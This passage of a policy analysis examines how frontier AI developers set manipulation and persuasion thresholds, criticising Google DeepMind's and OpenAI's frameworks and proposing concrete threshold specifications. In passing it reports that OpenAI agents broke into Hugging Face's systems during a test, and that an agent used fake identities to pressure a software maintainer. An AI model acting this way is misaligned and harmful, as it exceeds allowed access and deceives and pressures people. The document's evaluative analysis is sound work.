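4. The model beat the source without generative AI but showed "no significant uplift versus prior models" and did not reach the alert threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the CCL.

Google DeepMind bases its verdict on how often the model influenced people and on the harm that could follow. That is sensible, because the number of manipulative tactics the model used was a poor guide to its influence. But since the framework covers only harmful outcomes, it leaves out the harm to a person's autonomy that El-Sayed and colleagues describe.

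An odds ratio measures how much a conversation changes people's choices in an experiment. Whether the harm reaches "severe scale" also depends on how many people a manipulator reaches and how much each victim loses, so the two can't be compared directly. With the ten-point increase from the fraud example, reaching a million people would cause losses of $100 million if each extra victim lost $1,000, but only $100,000 if each lost $1, even though the experiment's odds ratio would be the same. An alert threshold for odds ratios therefore depends on assumptions about reach and losses, and outsiders need to see them to judge the verdict. The report's summary of results gives neither the assumptions nor the threshold.

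The comparison with earlier models is only weak reassurance, because small increases are easy to miss. If each new model multiplied the odds of changing someone's choice by 1.1, a study of ordinary size could easily miss each increase. After five models, the odds would be 1.6 times as high, enough to raise a success rate from 50% to 62%. The total increase would eventually cross a fixed alert threshold. But the 2026 framework lets Google DeepMind update an alert threshold when a model reaches it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical capability level (CCL) is still distant.

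The process does sometimes produce warnings. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind kept extra safeguards in place although it judged that the model had not reached the critical capability level (CCL). When the company can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it says so and adds safeguards, as it did at first for an earlier model's knowledge of biological and other weapons.

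The manipulation finding dates from November 2025 and applies to Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's framework requires a new assessment for each new frontier model, and for later versions whose new abilities could undermine the earlier justification. In July 2026, the company's frontier safety page still referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report, which can't establish that a later Gemini model is below the threshold.

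Tracking a capability also doesn't make a model less willing to use it. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from FAR.AI, reports that newer GPT and Claude models were less willing to persuade on harmful subjects in its test, while Gemini had become more willing. So Google, which has a manipulation threshold, did worse on this measure than OpenAI, which had stopped tracking persuasion. Developers need to measure both capability and willingness.

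### What Europe's code requires

Companies that don't track manipulation voluntarily must still assess it if they sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried because a draft had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. The final code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Its definition covers persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, whether aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers.

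METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework for AI developers. Under it, a developer evaluates the model with qualified staff and adequate resources, monitors it after release, brings in independent assessors and writes a report on each model. The developer also decides what level of risk would be unacceptable. An earlier version of the sample bases that decision on evaluation results, threat modelling, the scale and probability of harm, and a margin for uncertainty.

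OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the European code and a Californian law. Harmful manipulation is one of its four risk categories. Its threshold for severe harm is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, since it includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. In the fraud example, a scammer would need to reach 10 million people instead of 2 billion to meet that threshold, although thousands of separate scams might not count as a single incident.

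The other three categories each have three tiers that describe increasingly dangerous models, but harmful manipulation has none. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for those three but is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach to manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

That may be true of influence operations, but it leaves a gap in OpenAI's procedure. OpenAI says that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable. The manipulation category has returned without tiers, a threshold or an estimate of probability, so it is hard to see what the company reviews for it. OpenAI's description of the category also concentrates on public opinion and elections, and doesn't explicitly mention the high-stakes decision-makers in the code.

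### Other developers, and OpenAI since the summer of 2026

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Mowshowitz noted that other developers' similar frameworks had never included it. Google DeepMind has since added it to its own. Anthropic published an early persuasion experiment in 2024 and now reports on influence operations, but neither activity commits it to act when a model reaches a given level of persuasiveness.

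The European code goes further than the companies' own frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the manipulation provisions. Meta refused to sign. The AI Act still applies to Meta, but the company has not promised to follow the code's method of assessing manipulation.

OpenAI had a chance to restore persuasion to its Preparedness Framework after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to revise the framework. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes a revision built around monitoring, alignment and security, with no mention of persuasion. According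 to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still using the existing framework in September, when it placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds safety cases and several layers of protection against models that escape control. Judging by its announcements, OpenAI has not restored persuasion as a tracked category.

The summer's events nevertheless gave OpenAI a reason to test one kind of persuasion, social engineering. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber test, an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. A model that can manipulate people is more dangerous as a hacker, so a developer that tracks cyberattacks should include social engineering in those tests, whether or not it tracks persuasion separately.

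### What a defensible threshold would specify

A usable threshold has to start from a particular harm. Suppose a developer decides that nobody should be able to use its model to shift a national vote by more than half a percentage point in the last week of a campaign. It assumes that an operator could get 5% of voters into a conversation. The largest acceptable effect on those voters is then:

0.5 / 0.05 = 10 percentage points

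If the operator controlled a popular assistant and could reach 20% of voters, the threshold would fall to 2.5 points. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one setting and unacceptable in another, and the developer would have to review the threshold whenever its estimate of reach changed.

The developer also needs to say how sure it must be that a model is below the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a commentary on the second version, criticises OpenAI's sections on safeguards for not stating a level of assurance. For a persuasion test, a simple rule would be to report "not reached" only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below the threshold. With 5,000 people per group and an evenly divided vote, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the measured effect would have to be below 8 points to meet this rule for a 10-point threshold. With 500 people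 per group, it would have to be below about 4 points. This gives the developer a reason to run a large study, whereas requiring only "no significant increase" would favour a small one.

The table shows how a developer might fill in the remaining details for two harms. The second column uses the secret-code experiment described earlier.

| Part of the threshold | Swinging an election | Defrauding chosen people |
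|---|---|---|
| Claim | An operator who reaches 5% of voters can't shift the vote by more than 0.5 points | A fraudster can't get more than 5% of targets to hand over something valuable |
| Outcome | Which candidate people say they will vote for | Whether people give up a code worth £50 |
| Comparator | A neutral chat, to measure the effect; a canvasser, to measure what AI adds | A request on the first day, to measure the effect of contact; a trained human, to measure what AI adds |
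| Duration | One conversation, with a second survey on polling day | One month of contact |
| Population | Voters in the country concerned, including people who rarely discuss politics | People who control payments at work, and isolated people if an ethics board agrees |

The 5% limit for fraud is only an illustration. A developer would have to defend the limit it chooses by estimating how many people a fraudster could target and what they could lose. It should publish both limits before it runs the tests, so that it can't change them after an inconvenient result.
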